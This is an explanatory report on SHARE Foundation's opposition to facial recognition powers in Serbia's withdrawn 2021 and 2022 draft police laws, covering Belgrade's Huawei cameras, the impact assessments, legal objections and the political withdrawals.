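# SHARE Foundation's campaign against facial recognition in Serbia's draft Law on Internal Affairs

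## Why did Serbia's police need a new law to use facial recognition?

In September 2021 and again in December 2022, Serbia's Ministry of Interior, which runs the police, published a Draft Law on Internal Affairs. Both versions would have given the police legal authority to use facial recognition with cameras in public spaces. When the first draft appeared, the police had had cameras suitable for facial recognition on Belgrade's streets for more than two years, but no law let them process the faces those cameras filmed. The government withdrew the 2021 draft on 23 September 2021 and the 2022 draft on 26 December 2022, each time during public consultation.

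SHARE Foundation, a digital rights non-profit in Belgrade, opposed both drafts. It was founded in 2012 to advance human rights and freedoms online, according to its publication *Living under the watchful eye*, and belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a European network of such organisations. Although SHARE is a party to the dispute, its staff also produced much of the published evidence about Belgrade's cameras, largely from official documents they requested or archived.

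### How a camera network recognises a face

An ordinary surveillance camera sends its footage to a screen or a recorder. Facial recognition adds software that detects a face in the footage and converts it into a list of numbers, often called a template. Two pictures of the same person should give similar templates, and pictures of different people should not. The software compares the new template with templates from stored photographs and scores how similar they are. If a score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the system reports a possible match.

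To find one suspect on a busy street, facial recognition software has to measure every passing face and compare it with the suspect's. It therefore processes the biometric data (measurements of the body or face that can identify a particular person) of everyone who passes, even if it deletes the non-matches a second later. SHARE calls this mass biometric surveillance.

Scanning more people also produces more false matches. If 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand, the police receive about 100 false alerts while looking for one person. SHARE Foundation cited 2018 research by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that on average 95% of matches from police systems in the United Kingdom wrongly identified innocent people. That figure is a share of the matches, not of all the faces scanned, and the systems are now old.

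Who the software can identify depends on which stored photographs it searches. Milan Marinović, Serbia's Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection (the Commissioner), heads the independent data protection authority. He told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the police have one database of missing people and criminals, and another of ordinary people, built from identity cards and passports. Searching the first can find someone the police are already looking for, while searching the second could identify almost any citizen who walks past a camera. Marinović wanted the two kept apart, with limited access to the second.

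### The Huawei purchase

Serbia's Interior Ministry began talks with the Chinese company Huawei about a "Safe Society" project in 2011, according to SHARE Foundation's *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade*, which reports the Ministry's replies to information requests. The Ministry and Huawei signed a memorandum in 2014 and a strategic partnership agreement in 2017. The agreement covered "safe city" technology, a package of cameras, communications and software for policing a city. RFE/RL traces Serbia's interest in the technology to a hit-and-run in Belgrade in 2014. The driver fled to China, Serbian police sent photographs, and Chinese police found him within three days with the help of a surveillance network that included facial recognition. The arrest may have sped up the purchase, but the talks with Huawei had already begun.

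Most Belgraders first heard of the plan in early 2019, when the interior minister, Nebojša Stefanović, and the police director, Vladimir Rebić, announced that within two years the police would install 1,000 cameras with facial and licence-plate recognition at 800 locations in the city. Rebić said on television that work on facial recognition was in its final stage and that the police had chosen the locations after a broad analysis of crime in Belgrade.

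SHARE asked for that analysis, the locations, the procurement papers and any assessment of the effect on personal data. The Ministry answered that the procurement papers were confidential. It also said that no document contained the locations or the analysis, which seems to contradict what Rebić had just said. It responded to the request for an assessment by saying that the new data protection law did not apply yet.

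Huawei had disclosed more in a case study on its website. SHARE Foundation's *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019) summarised it. Huawei said it had tested nine cameras at five locations, including the Ministry's headquarters and a sports arena, and that facial recognition was one of the functions that worked. It had then installed 100 high-definition cameras at more than 60 locations. The page disappeared from Huawei's site soon after SHARE published its article, but an archived copy survives. The price never became public. Gomez's report for Euronews, *Should citizens in Belgrade be concerned by newly installed surveillance cameras?* (2021), gives only an estimate by critics of tens of millions of euros.

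Published camera counts range from about a hundred to about 8,000 because they cover different things. Two of them come from documents the Ministry wrote for the Commissioner. Civil society organisations reported one in the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Analiza procene uticaja obrade na zaštitu podataka o ličnosti* (2019), and SHARE staff the other in the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Biometrics in Belgrade* (2021).

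| Figure | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | Cameras in place at 61 Belgrade locations after the project's first phase | The Ministry in September 2019, via the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy |
| 1,000 | Cameras planned for 800 Belgrade locations | The minister and the police director, early 2019 |
| 2,000 | Cameras planned for Belgrade, in a later announcement | The minister, July 2019 |
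| 8,100 | All the cameras the police were to have, including those on uniforms and vehicles and in mobile terminals | The Ministry in April 2020, via the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung |
| Over 1,055 | Cameras on a public map, at 473 Belgrade locations | SHARE's Thousands of Cameras initiative, 20 March 2021 |

RFE/RL reports that the authorities purchased 8,000 surveillance cameras. This is probably the Ministry's figure of 8,100, rounded. If so, it includes every type of device and gives little indication of how many cameras are on Belgrade's streets.

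### What the data protection law demanded

In November 2018, Serbia adopted a new Law on Personal Data Protection, modelled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The law took effect in August 2019 and has no separate section on video surveillance. According to SHARE, which cites the Commissioner's annual report for 2018, the Ministry of Justice had argued for leaving the subject to a special law. Nobody had proposed one by the middle of 2019, so the police project fell under the general rules.

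One of those rules concerns the data protection impact assessment. Anyone planning processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk must carry out such an assessment before starting. about:intel, a European discussion site on surveillance, notes that the law also obliges them to ask for the Commissioner's opinion. For police work the assessment must contain four things:

- a comprehensive description of the planned processing;
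- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people concerned;
- the measures planned against those risks;
- the technical, organisational and staffing measures that will protect the data and prove compliance.

Article 13 separately allows the police to process personal data only where their tasks make it necessary and a law provides for it. That law must specify at least the aims, the data and the purposes. Even a thorough impact assessment cannot replace such a law.

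Both rules rest on the tests of necessity and proportionality. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Serbia, a state may interfere with private life only if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the measure is necessary in a democratic society. Fighting crime is widely accepted as a legitimate aim, but necessity is harder to show. The state has to explain why it cannot rely on something less intrusive, such as cameras without recognition software, or fewer cameras at places with a proven crime problem. Proportionality means weighing the gain in safety against the intrusion on everyone filmed.

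### The assessment of 2019

The Ministry sent its first impact assessment to the Commissioner on 23 September 2019. In November, SHARE, Partners for Democratic Change Serbia (Partners Serbia) and the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, a think tank, published a joint analysis of it. They credited the Ministry with producing the document quickly and found the most satisfactory part to be its technical section, which described an isolated network, a firewall, logged access and different permission levels for different users.

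The three organisations thought the rest of the assessment fell below the legal minimum. The Ministry had listed automatic face recognition among the tools for the project's second phase but had not made clear whether the assessment covered that phase. It also had not explained when officers would use the software, whose biometric data it would search, whether anyone would check a match, or how long the results would stay on file. The Ministry argued that police filming in a public place is a legitimate activity and so cannot endanger privacy. The organisations replied that the law requires an assessment because some lawful activities carry high risks. The only risk the Ministry named was human error by the system's users. It overlooked discrimination and the effect on protest and free expression, so it proposed no measures against them.

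The organisations also disputed the benefits. The Ministry had written, without a source, that British criminologists think cameras can contribute significantly to crime prevention, and some pages later that the few existing studies disagree. The organisations pointed to a 2019 review of 76 evaluations, in which cameras reduced property and drug crime, above all in car parks, but did not significantly reduce violent crime. That evidence concerns video surveillance in general and does not show how much facial recognition would add. The Ministry had given no data on Serbian crime that might help to answer that question.

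The argument that mattered most for the later drafts was over whether existing law gave the police a legal basis for facial recognition. The Ministry relied on the Law on Police and a law on police records. The records law gave the Ministry some support, since it mentions equipment for recognising and identifying people and lists finding offenders and missing persons from biometric facial data among the permitted uses of recordings. But it defines video surveillance as watching and recording a space and transmitting the signal, with no mention of recognition. It also doesn't define recognition equipment or specify which biometric data the police may collect, from whom or how. The Law on Police provides for filming and photography in public places and for reading licence plates. The three organisations concluded that neither law was specific enough to meet Article 13, and they called on the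 Ministry to suspend the project.

### Two refusals

The Commissioner similarly found that the Ministry had not carried out the assessment as the law requires, according to SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade*.

The Ministry tried again in April 2020, during Serbia's coronavirus state of emergency. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung paper describes the revised version as more revealing than the first. The Ministry now planned to detect the face of every person walking through an area under surveillance. It also planned to use the system for "profiling", without explaining the term, and to share data with loosely defined "authorized recipients". The Commissioner refused this version too, noting that the Ministry still had not delivered the required documents and had no legal basis for processing biometric data from video surveillance of public spaces.

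Accounts differ slightly on why the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection objected to the two assessments. In EDRi's *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure*, SHARE wrote that the Commissioner cited the missing legal basis both times. Andrej Petrovski, SHARE's head of technology, told Gomez that neither assessment had been comprehensive enough. These accounts come from SHARE, but the Commissioner (2022) also declared, after an inspection in January 2022, that the police had no legal basis for facial recognition. To introduce it, they would need a complete legal framework, an impact assessment and adequate protective measures.

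The Ministry had by then publicly accepted much of this. At a parliamentary hearing on 10 May 2021, Slobodan Nedeljković, one of its senior officials, said that the facial recognition system was not in use, in part because the Commissioner had found no legal basis for it. Two months later, EU spokesperson Ana Pisonero told Gomez that Serbia had suspended biometric data processing until it amended the relevant legislation. RFE/RL reports that the government, under pressure from civil society, asked the Ministry to develop a legal framework. Petrovski told the broadcaster that "they first bought the equipment and then tried to legalize it."

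So the Ministry began drafting a new police law. The law could provide the missing legal basis, but it would not in itself make the system necessary or proportionate. Ana Toskić Cvetinović, who directs Partners Serbia, was still making that objection after the second draft. In *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia*, she complained that no one had offered a comprehensive analysis of how unsafe the country was or why biometric surveillance was the right remedy.

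### Thousands of Cameras

SHARE built public opposition while the Ministry revised its paperwork. It gathered lawyers, technologists, artists, activists and worried residents in a citizens' initiative called Thousands of Cameras (#hiljadekamera). Volunteers went on "camera hunts" in their neighbourhoods and sent in photographs with their locations. SHARE also organised a datathon, a working session on data, to create a single platform for the initiative. The website went live in May 2020 with an interactive map.

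By 20 March 2021 the map covered 473 locations, while the Ministry's own website listed 243. The map gave residents a public record of the cameras while the Ministry was refusing to release its contracts. However, photographs of the cameras could not show whether they were connected to recognition software or how the police used the images.

In July 2020 SHARE released a ten-minute documentary about the system, and EDRi (2020) lists Serbia's data protection authority among the participants. A crowdfunding campaign raised more than a million dinars, about 9,000 euros. In November 2020 the initiative launched a petition called "Don't film my face". BIZLife's *More than 1,000 cameras in Belgrade, petition against biometric surveillance launched* reported that the petition called on the government and parliament to ban biometric surveillance immediately, and on the Ministry to disclose what it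 had bought, at what price and how it used the system.

The petition had more than 16,800 signatures by spring 2021. It was part of SHARE's work in Reclaim Your Face, EDRi's campaign for a Europe-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance. Members of the European Parliament added their own letter that April. When the Ministry published its first draft in September, SHARE already had a legal analysis, two refusals by the Commissioner and a list of supporters to call on.

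## What would the two drafts have allowed, and what were the objections?

Both drafts would have let the police extract biometric data from the face of anyone their cameras filmed. The main difference is that in 2022 the Ministry also wrote rules on how long to keep the data and when officers could search them.

### The 2021 draft

Article 44 of the 2021 draft, on the police's data processing systems, allowed the police to use parts of their audio and video surveillance system for automatic face detection, including processing biometric data about the face and body. The Independent Journalists' Association of Serbia (NUNS) sent the Ministry its comments, *Komentari i predlozi Nezavisnog udruženja novinara Srbije na Nacrt zakona* (2021), on 18 September. It objected that Article 44 did not tie the system to a particular crime, so the system could apparently run all the time. The article also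 let the police connect the system to those of other state bodies, provincial and municipal authorities, and any other legal entity. It did not name these bodies or give a purpose, although the data protection law requires a purpose.

Several other articles affected how officers could use the system:

- Article 57 made recognising people by their biometric facial features a police power.
- Article 58 let officers use their powers on their own initiative and made them responsible for judging whether the legal conditions existed.
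- Article 88 let officers gather information, including through the data processing systems, before they had grounds to suspect that anyone had committed an offence.
- Article 158 left it to the minister to regulate how the police used audio and video surveillance.

NUNS was most worried that these articles together would let an officer follow someone's movements through the street cameras without a suspected offence, an order from a prosecutor or judge, or any time limit. The association also argued that Article 158 conflicted with Serbia's constitution, which requires a law, not a minister's order, to regulate the collection and use of personal data.

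The draft also had a practical problem, because Serbia's Criminal Procedure Code had no procedure for recognition by software. Under the Code, recognition is a way of gathering evidence in which a witness picks a suspect out of a line-up or a set of photographs, on the order of a prosecutor or court. According to NUNS, it was therefore unclear whether a court could accept a computer match as evidence, or whether an officer had to make a written record of it.

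The Ministry had not prepared an impact assessment for the 2021 draft. In its comments, the Open Society Foundation in Serbia (Fondacija za otvoreno društvo, 2021) reported that the Ministry's representatives told a public meeting in Belgrade on 17 September that the analysis behind the draft was spread over many documents, which were neither available nor organised into a whole. The foundation acknowledged that the draft partly limited whom the police could target, though in broad terms, and asked the Ministry to remove Articles 44, 68, 69 and 71 and the recognition power in Article 57.

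SHARE's comments were similar. It called for a moratorium and for the immediate removal of several articles, as Martinović and Adamović recount in *On the Application of Biometric Surveillance* (2023). SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* (2021) adds that the Ministry had not assessed in detail how the system would affect vulnerable groups, journalists and activists.

### The 2022 package

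The Ministry's second attempt consisted of three documents. Article 44 of the new draft law again provided for the camera system, this time as a set of fixed and mobile cameras with analytical software, parts of which would process biometric data. The companion Draft Law on Data Processing and Records in Internal Affairs covered storage, and a working draft of an impact assessment described how the system would operate.

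The Ministry's working group had produced a first version of that assessment in May 2022 and a second in November. According to SHARE Foundation's *Biometrics again in the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2022), the Ministry accepted some of SHARE's comments on the May version but left essential issues unresolved.

| | 2021 draft | 2022 package |
|---|---|---|
| Whose faces the system processes | Anyone the cameras film | Anyone the cameras film |
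| When officers may identify someone | Article 44 has no link to a particular offence | To find an offender or a missing victim, for offences prosecuted ex officio |
| Storage of facial data | No time limit, according to NUNS | Photos with biometric features for up to 72 hours |
| Types of search | Not defined, according to NUNS's account | Automated and semi-automated |
| Other operators' systems | Connection to those of public bodies and any legal entity | Access to video feeds, including private ones, according to Amnesty International |
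| Impact assessment | None | Working drafts of May and November 2022 |

The storage limit and the list of purposes were improvements. But Bojan Elek of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy called the new text a "made-up" version of the old one, apparently meaning that the changes were cosmetic. Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act* reports that he told the newspaper *Politika* that Serbia would get a police force tailored to the ruling party instead of to citizens. "Made-up" seems partly fair for facial recognition, since the Ministry had restricted what officers could do with the data, but the cameras would still have collected it from everyone.

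Some of the new restrictions also had a weak legal basis. Both draft laws mentioned automated and semi-automated searches, but only the impact assessment explained the difference, according to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws* (2022). Parliament does not vote on an impact assessment, so the Ministry could presumably have changed the definitions later without amending the law.

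### A passer-by under the 2022 rules

Suppose a woman walks past a police camera. The software detects her face, captures a photo and extracts biometric data from it. The police may then keep the photo, with its biometric features, for up to 72 hours. Nobody suspects her of anything, and no judge has to approve the collection or the storage, because the package treated both as ordinary police powers. SHARE Foundation notes that Serbian law requires a court order for "special evidentiary actions", covert methods such as phone tapping.

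The software would search automatically as a woman walks past a camera. The impact assessment limited these real-time searches to chosen locations or to persons defined by "security profiles". If the police were looking for a robbery suspect on that street, the software would compare her face with his. If it found no match, it would raise no alert, but her photo would stay in storage for the rest of the 72-hour storage period.

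A semi-automated search would come later. Say a shopkeeper reports on Tuesday a robbery that took place on the same street on Monday morning. An officer can compare the stored biometric data of people who passed the camera with the Ministry's other databases. If these include the one built from identity cards and passports, the officer can learn the woman's name even though she has no criminal record. The officer can then also use a semi-automated search to trace where else the cameras recorded her.

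The police were to delete photos with biometric features within 72 hours but store the video recordings separately. If they kept the video for longer, they could in principle have extracted the faces from it again.

The officer may search in this case because robbery is prosecuted ex officio, meaning the public prosecutor pursues it without a private complaint. Most crimes in Serbia fall into this category, including many minor ones. The draft also covered preparatory offences and searches for missing victims of crime. It apparently did not cover people who had simply got lost, even though finding missing people is one of the more popular arguments for the technology.

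It is unclear whether police would need a court order to identify someone using facial recognition. The draft made identification subject to the Criminal Procedure Code, but the Code sets different conditions for different special evidentiary actions, and SHARE Foundation could not establish which would apply.

### The case for the law

The Ministry's main argument, set out in the explanatory note to the 2021 draft, was that giving the police a legal basis for automatic detection of faces and licence plates should help to prevent crime, solve more cases and lead to more arrests. NUNS quotes this passage and points out that the Ministry gave no data on how well such systems work.

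Defenders of the draft also argued during the 2021 consultation that public safety outweighs the risk of misuse, because abuses are serious but rare. Fondacija za otvoreno društvo agreed that safety is a legitimate interest but replied that the frequency of abuse was not the main issue, since the state would have to justify processing everyone's face even if every officer followed the rules. The foundation also suspected that the system would mostly catch honest citizens and clumsy criminals, because analyses had not shown that mass surveillance reduces organised crime or terrorism.

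Biometric Update reports that the Professional Association of the Police welcomed the 2022 draft and warned against giving it "political connotations". The association noted that countries across the European Union had long been debating facial recognition. Much of that debate was about whether to ban or restrict it.

A better argument for some kind of legislation is that Belgrade already had the cameras, and a law can set limits that courts and inspectors can enforce. The 2022 package contained some limits, and its restrictions on real-time searches supported the Ministry's assurance that it would not use the system indiscriminately. But SHARE objected mainly to data collection, which those restrictions did not cover.

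SHARE Foundation said it was "absolutely opposed to any use of biometric surveillance in public spaces", so it would not have accepted a stricter law either. A better draft could have met some of its objections, but others would apply to any law permitting the technology.

### SHARE's objections

SHARE set out its case against the 2022 package in a position paper that December. According to Biometric Update, the paper raised six considerations: necessity, proportionality, mass processing, the right to privacy, the effect on other rights, and a history of abuse and mistrust.

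The Ministry had the burden of proving that facial recognition was necessary, and it had not done so in public. SHARE Foundation raised this point repeatedly in meetings with officials between the two drafts. According to Martinović and Adamović, the Commissioner had made a similar criticism of the first impact assessment, finding that the proposed surveillance lacked a concrete purpose based on well-established facts. These objections do not prove that facial recognition would be useless to the Serbian police. The Ministry could have given its critics evidence to test, for example by publishing the number of serious cases in which officers had clear footage of a suspect but could not identify him.

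Proportionality is more contested, because the 72-hour limit and the restrictions on searches made the system less intrusive. But the Ministry could have limited the system further by reserving searches for serious crimes, requiring a judge's approval for each one, or deleting non-matching faces immediately. Immediate deletion would have ruled out most semi-automated searches, which suggests that the Ministry wanted the stored data for investigations as well as live alerts.

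Amnesty International's *Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs of Republic of Serbia* (2023), completed a month after the withdrawal, takes a stricter position. It argues that the state must reasonably suspect a particular person before putting that person under surveillance. Scanning a crowd can't meet this condition, even when the police are looking for one named suspect. On this view, no storage limit would be short enough, and searching stored images is as objectionable as live recognition.

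SHARE's objection to mass processing has the firmest factual basis, since the Ministry's own documents described face detection during recording, extraction of biometric data and storage. Martinović and Adamović explain that European Union law gives biometric data special protection only when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. This offers some support for the argument that a stored face is harmless until somebody searches for it, but the argument is not very convincing here because the police would have kept the photos to identify people later.

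Whether the package would have violated the right to privacy depends largely on whether its measures were necessary and proportionate. Amnesty International considered the proposal "likely to be incompatible" with the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. No court ruled on the package, because it never became law. In a related case, Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights found in July 2023 that Russia had violated the rights to privacy and free expression by using facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester in the Moscow metro. The Court stressed the need for detailed rules and strong safeguards but did not forbid police facial recognition altogether. The ruling supports SHARE's criticism of vague powers more than its demand for a complete ban.

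The effect on other rights would probably have been greatest at protests. People often feel safe at a demonstration because they are anonymous in the crowd, and Amnesty International expected some to stay at home if the police could identify them from a distance. NUNS feared that if the police could combine street cameras, private cameras and phone records, reporters would have practically no way to meet sources without exposing them. Neither organisation measured these effects in Serbia, but the reasoning is plausible, especially for people who investigate officials.

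Amnesty also warned that the software would misidentify people with darker skin more often. One of the studies it cites, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested programs that classify faces by gender, a different task from matching a face to an identity. Amnesty's comments include no test of the equipment Serbia had bought.

SHARE's last objection was that the authorities had not earned enough trust to hold this power. According to *Social Controls*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, Stefanović used photos from surveillance cameras to intimidate protesters in 2019, when he was interior minister. NUNS listed failures to protect personal data in the public sector, including a Privatisation Agency database that exposed the national identity numbers of every adult citizen. These cases involve ordinary footage and poor data security, so they are not evidence that the police had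 misused facial recognition, but they do make it harder to rely on officers' judgement. Both drafts relied on that judgement, the 2021 draft in Article 58 and the 2022 package by letting the police collect and store biometric data without a court order.

### Comparisons with the rest of Europe

SHARE Foundation warned in September 2021 that the draft would make Serbia the first European country to conduct permanent, indiscriminate surveillance of its citizens in public spaces. This is wrong, or at least too strong, for Europe as a whole, because Moscow's authorities had begun using facial recognition across much of the city's camera network in early 2020, when Russia was still a member of the Council of Europe.

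The claim is easier to defend for the European Union and the countries applying to join it, with the emphasis on "permanent" and "indiscriminate". Even then, Serbia was not alone in considering such a law. Biometric Update's *Portuguese lawmakers try to unshackle biometric mass surveillance alarms ring* reports that in October 2021 EDRi urged Portugal's main parties to reject a bill it considered very similar to the Serbian draft. A legal power to film and analyse everyone is also different from a working national system, and the cameras that had caused the dispute were in Belgrade.

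Aleksandar Vulin, the interior minister responsible for the 2021 draft, made his own comparison with London. London has far more cameras than Belgrade, and its Metropolitan Police began operational use of live facial recognition in early 2020. But the force used it for a few hours at a time, at chosen places, to look for people on a watchlist. It stopped during the pandemic and resumed in early 2022, so in 2021 London had nothing like the permanent system that Article 44 would have permitted. British campaigners disputed whether even this limited use had a proper legal basis.

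### Police powers unrelated to cameras

Critics opposed the drafts not only over facial recognition but also over entry into homes and detention. In the 2021 draft, NUNS objected to a ban on publishing the identity of officers who were using their powers, and to binding instructions from the minister that officers could refuse only if obeying would be a crime. Amnesty International's comments on the 2022 draft concentrated on protests. Article 116 would have let the police order a group to disperse if it had gathered illegally or its behaviour could disturb public order. If people disobeyed, officers could choose from 11 means of coercion, including water cannon, dogs, chemical agents and electroshock equipment. The draft counted sitting or kneeling in defiance of an order as passive resistance, so officers could have used force against an entirely peaceful crowd. Article 25 would have let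 the police director allow unspecified "other entities" to call themselves police. Amnesty found this particularly worrying because unidentified men in civilian clothes had handled protesters violently in several Serbian towns in 2021 and 2022.

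## How were the two drafts opposed, and why were they withdrawn?

### The consultation of 2021

The Ministry posted the 2021 draft on its website in August, and it became a public controversy in September. According to Civic Space Watch's *SERBIA* (2021), Bojan Elek of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy told the newspaper *Danas* that the draft had appeared without notice. Elek coordinated the civil society group that follows the policing part of Serbia's EU accession talks, and the Ministry had not consulted the group. The government's plan had mentioned only amendments to the existing Law on Police, so even specialists were surprised by an entirely new law.

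SHARE Foundation says the consultation lasted three weeks and received modest publicity. Civic Space Watch says it lasted five days, ending on Saturday 18 September, compared with a year for the previous police law. The five-day figure probably covers only the public meetings in Belgrade, Novi Sad and Niš. Even three weeks was short for a law so long that its summary took two hours to read.

Most of the known responses came at the end. On 17 September, the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's press release *Draft Law on Internal Affairs opens up space for misuse* (2021) criticised the draft for preserving political influence over the police and weakening the rules on transparency. SHARE submitted its legal comments the next day. It demanded the removal of the biometric articles and a moratorium on the technology's use. Removing the articles alone would have left the cameras in place, and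 the Ministry had once argued that existing law already allowed facial recognition. A moratorium would have ruled out its use under any law. The United Nations had called for an international moratorium on such systems days earlier, which made SHARE's demand look less extreme.

EDRi wrote to the Serbian government and the ministries of interior and justice. It argued that capturing and automatically analysing people's biometric data in public spaces was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which Serbia ratified in 2004. Diego Naranjo, EDRi's head of policy, said that while data protection authorities elsewhere were calling for protection from harmful technology, Serbia was "moving in a dangerously different direction".

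By 22 September the dispute had reached the foreign press. Dizdarevic (2021), in *New law to allow mass biometric surveillance of Serbian population*, reported SHARE's submission and EDRi's letter, and the Italian news agency ANSA quoted Naranjo at length in *Serbia:NGO, concerns for law leading to 'total surveillance'*. Both articles drew heavily on SHARE's own material, so they do little to confirm its warning. On the same day, in *Serbia’s Draft Law on Internal Affairs Undermines Human Rights* (2021), the Swedish human rights organisation Civil Rights Defenders called on the authorities not to adopt the draft in its current form. It objected to the lack of judicial oversight and to the threat to free speech as well as privacy.

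### Members of the European Parliament in 2021

Five Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had written to the interior minister, Aleksandar Vulin, on 27 April 2021, about four months before the draft appeared. All five sat on the Parliament's delegation to a joint committee with Serbian parliamentarians. They were Viola von Cramon-Taubadel and Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield of the Greens/EFA, Andreas Schieder of the Socialists and Democrats, Klemen Grošelj of Renew Europe and Helmut Scholz of The Left. The full text is in Viola von Cramon's *Open letter to Serbian Ministry of Interior on biometric mass surveillance* (2021).

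In their letter about the Huawei cameras, the MEPs asked Vulin what the Ministry had paid, how many devices it had bought and installed, whether it was using their facial recognition features, and what happened to the data. They considered the technology neither necessary nor proportionate, especially given Belgrade's low crime rate. The draft law had not yet been published, so they could not ask him to withdraw it, but they did ask whether new legislation was planned in the next twelve months and how he would deal with the missing legal basis. Although the MEPs were hardly hoping for a new police law, it was one possible way to provide that basis.

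Delbos-Corfield, a French member of the European Parliament's Greens/EFA group, made a separate statement in September, after the draft had come out. She spoke as an individual member, not for the Parliament. SHARE Foundation quotes her call for the government to immediately drop the draft's provisions on biometric mass surveillance. She also warned that such technology magnifies the discrimination that marginalised groups already face. The Ministry could have met her demand by deleting a few articles, but the government eventually withdrew the whole draft.

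### Vučić's "formal reason"

On 23 September, Vulin announced that he was withdrawing the draft at President Aleksandar Vučić's request. He and Vučić explained the decision very differently.

NUNS's *Serbia’s Vucic blames himself for withdrawal of law on internal affairs* reports that Vučić took the blame for the withdrawal when he spoke to reporters in Budapest, where he was attending a demography summit. He called the reason formal, saying Serbia should not adopt such an important law six months before elections. He denied acting under pressure and said he had no idea what the draft proposed. He had apologised to Vulin. On the future of "that or similar drafts", he said only that nothing would happen before the election.

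Vulin, by contrast, presented the withdrawal as a defeat, and the next day he called the draft brilliant. In the statement that Civic Space Watch reproduces, he claimed that several Western intelligence services had used their agents in the media, NGOs and political parties to prepare violent protests in Serbia. He said that Vučić had considered all the facts and asked him to withdraw the draft. He added that his own opponents would now have to find "some other reason for the blood on the streets of Belgrade". Vulin gave no evidence of a foreign plot, but his statement implies that the president expected unrest over the draft, while Vučić was insisting that the decision was about the electoral calendar.

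In *Draft withdrawal a step towards moratorium on biometric surveillance*, SHARE Foundation welcomed Vulin's decision as a first step, repeated its demand for a moratorium and asked for a broad public debate before the government tried to regulate such technology again. The government did not declare a moratorium, but the Ministry began consulting.

### Seven meetings

The first meeting took place on 30 September 2021, a week after the withdrawal. The meetings continued for 14 months, and SHARE lists seven of them. Representatives of SHARE, its Thousands of Cameras initiative, other civil society organisations and universities took part.

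| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2021 | The need for consultations after civil society's criticism of the draft |
| 29 October 2021 | How the video surveillance system works, especially its processing of biometric data |
| 21 December 2021 | Protection of personal data when using biometric surveillance |
| 22 February 2022 | The impact assessment for biometric processing |
| 13 May 2022 | The working group's first draft of the impact assessment |
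| 18 July 2022 | Other disputed provisions of the draft law |
| 30 November 2022 | The working group's second draft of the impact assessment |

At these meetings SHARE repeated its objections on necessity and proportionality and repeatedly cited Serbia's domestic and international legal obligations. It also insisted that the Commissioner would have to approve an impact assessment before anyone considered the matter further. RFE/RL reports that the Commissioner's office also took part in some of the consultations. Marinović, the Commissioner, told the broadcaster that he would not approve any law until it properly protected ordinary citizens' data.

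SHARE does not say which of its comments on the May version of the impact assessment the Ministry accepted. In December, SHARE sent further comments on the November version. By then the Ministry was publishing the new draft law, so these comments probably came too late to affect it.

Agreement was unlikely because the Ministry wanted to know how to write a lawful system into the police law, while SHARE opposed any use of biometric surveillance in public spaces. Between the two drafts, SHARE's Petrovski told RFE/RL that abuse of the technology was "just something that isn't preventable", pointing to a lack of accountability for past abuses in Serbia. Better safeguards would not answer that objection. The meetings also concentrated on cameras. Only the July 2022 meeting dealt specifically with the draft's other disputed provisions, several of which, including police entry into homes, caused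 almost as much anger as facial recognition when the second draft appeared.

### The second draft in December 2022

In its analysis *Pushing and Pulling*, prEUgovor, a coalition of Serbian organisations that monitors the accession process, called the new draft law the most important of six that the Ministry put out for public debate that month. The coalition considered the draft slightly better than the 2021 version but recommended that the Ministry start from scratch. The government replied that this was unacceptable.

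SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance* reports that the government extended the consultation, initially planned for three weeks, at the request of civil society organisations. There were two public sessions before the withdrawal. SHARE published its analysis of the drafts on 20 December.

The Ministry had promised not to use the system indiscriminately. Filip Milošević of SHARE told the Balkan news site European Western Balkans, in *Withdrawal of the Draft Law on Internal Affairs in Serbia*, that this promise was either a misunderstanding of the technology or "simply a false narrative", because the software has to process every face. He also said that police officers had searched mobile operators' records hundreds of thousands of times without the required court decisions, and he saw no reason to expect more restraint with faces. He thought Serbia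 was too safe to need the system, since the police were already doing their job quite well.

Beta Briefing (2022) reported that by 21 December the draft had been provoking strong reactions for several weeks. Most complaints concerned facial recognition and the power to enter private property without a court warrant. The news site Mašina interviewed critics who expected the law to frighten activists and other citizens into silence.

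Opposition parties were more prominent than they had been at the previous year's meetings. Marinika Tepić, who led a parliamentary group, called the draft dangerous for the regime's political opponents and for journalists. At a protest in Pionirski Park in Belgrade, the lawyer Čedomir Stojković warned that the law would turn Serbia into a "black hole" in Europe. According to NUNS's *Serbian Govt*, the People's Party said it would call citizens to "large and massive protests" unless the government withdrew the draft.

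A group of MEPs also wrote to the prime minister, Ana Brnabić. Unlike the letter of April 2021, this one can be traced only through press reports, which do not give its text, exact date or signatories. European Western Balkans reports that the MEPs told her biometric surveillance was unacceptable and prohibited in the European Union. If they did say it was prohibited, they overstated the law, because the EU was still negotiating its Artificial Intelligence Act. Toskić Cvetinović noted in early 2023 that the act's final form was uncertain, although most MEPs wanted a ban. prEUgovor confirms that MEPs intervened but gives no details.

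Brnabić ordered the withdrawal on Monday 26 December "in consultation and in agreement with" the new interior minister, Bratislav Gašić, according to the Serbian Government's announcement, *Draft law on internal affairs withdrawn from the adoption procedure*. The government said that work on the draft would continue through broad consultations, in line with talks Brnabić had held with "relevant organisations" in the preceding days. The aim was to clear up the public's doubts and ensure that everyone understood the law's intent.

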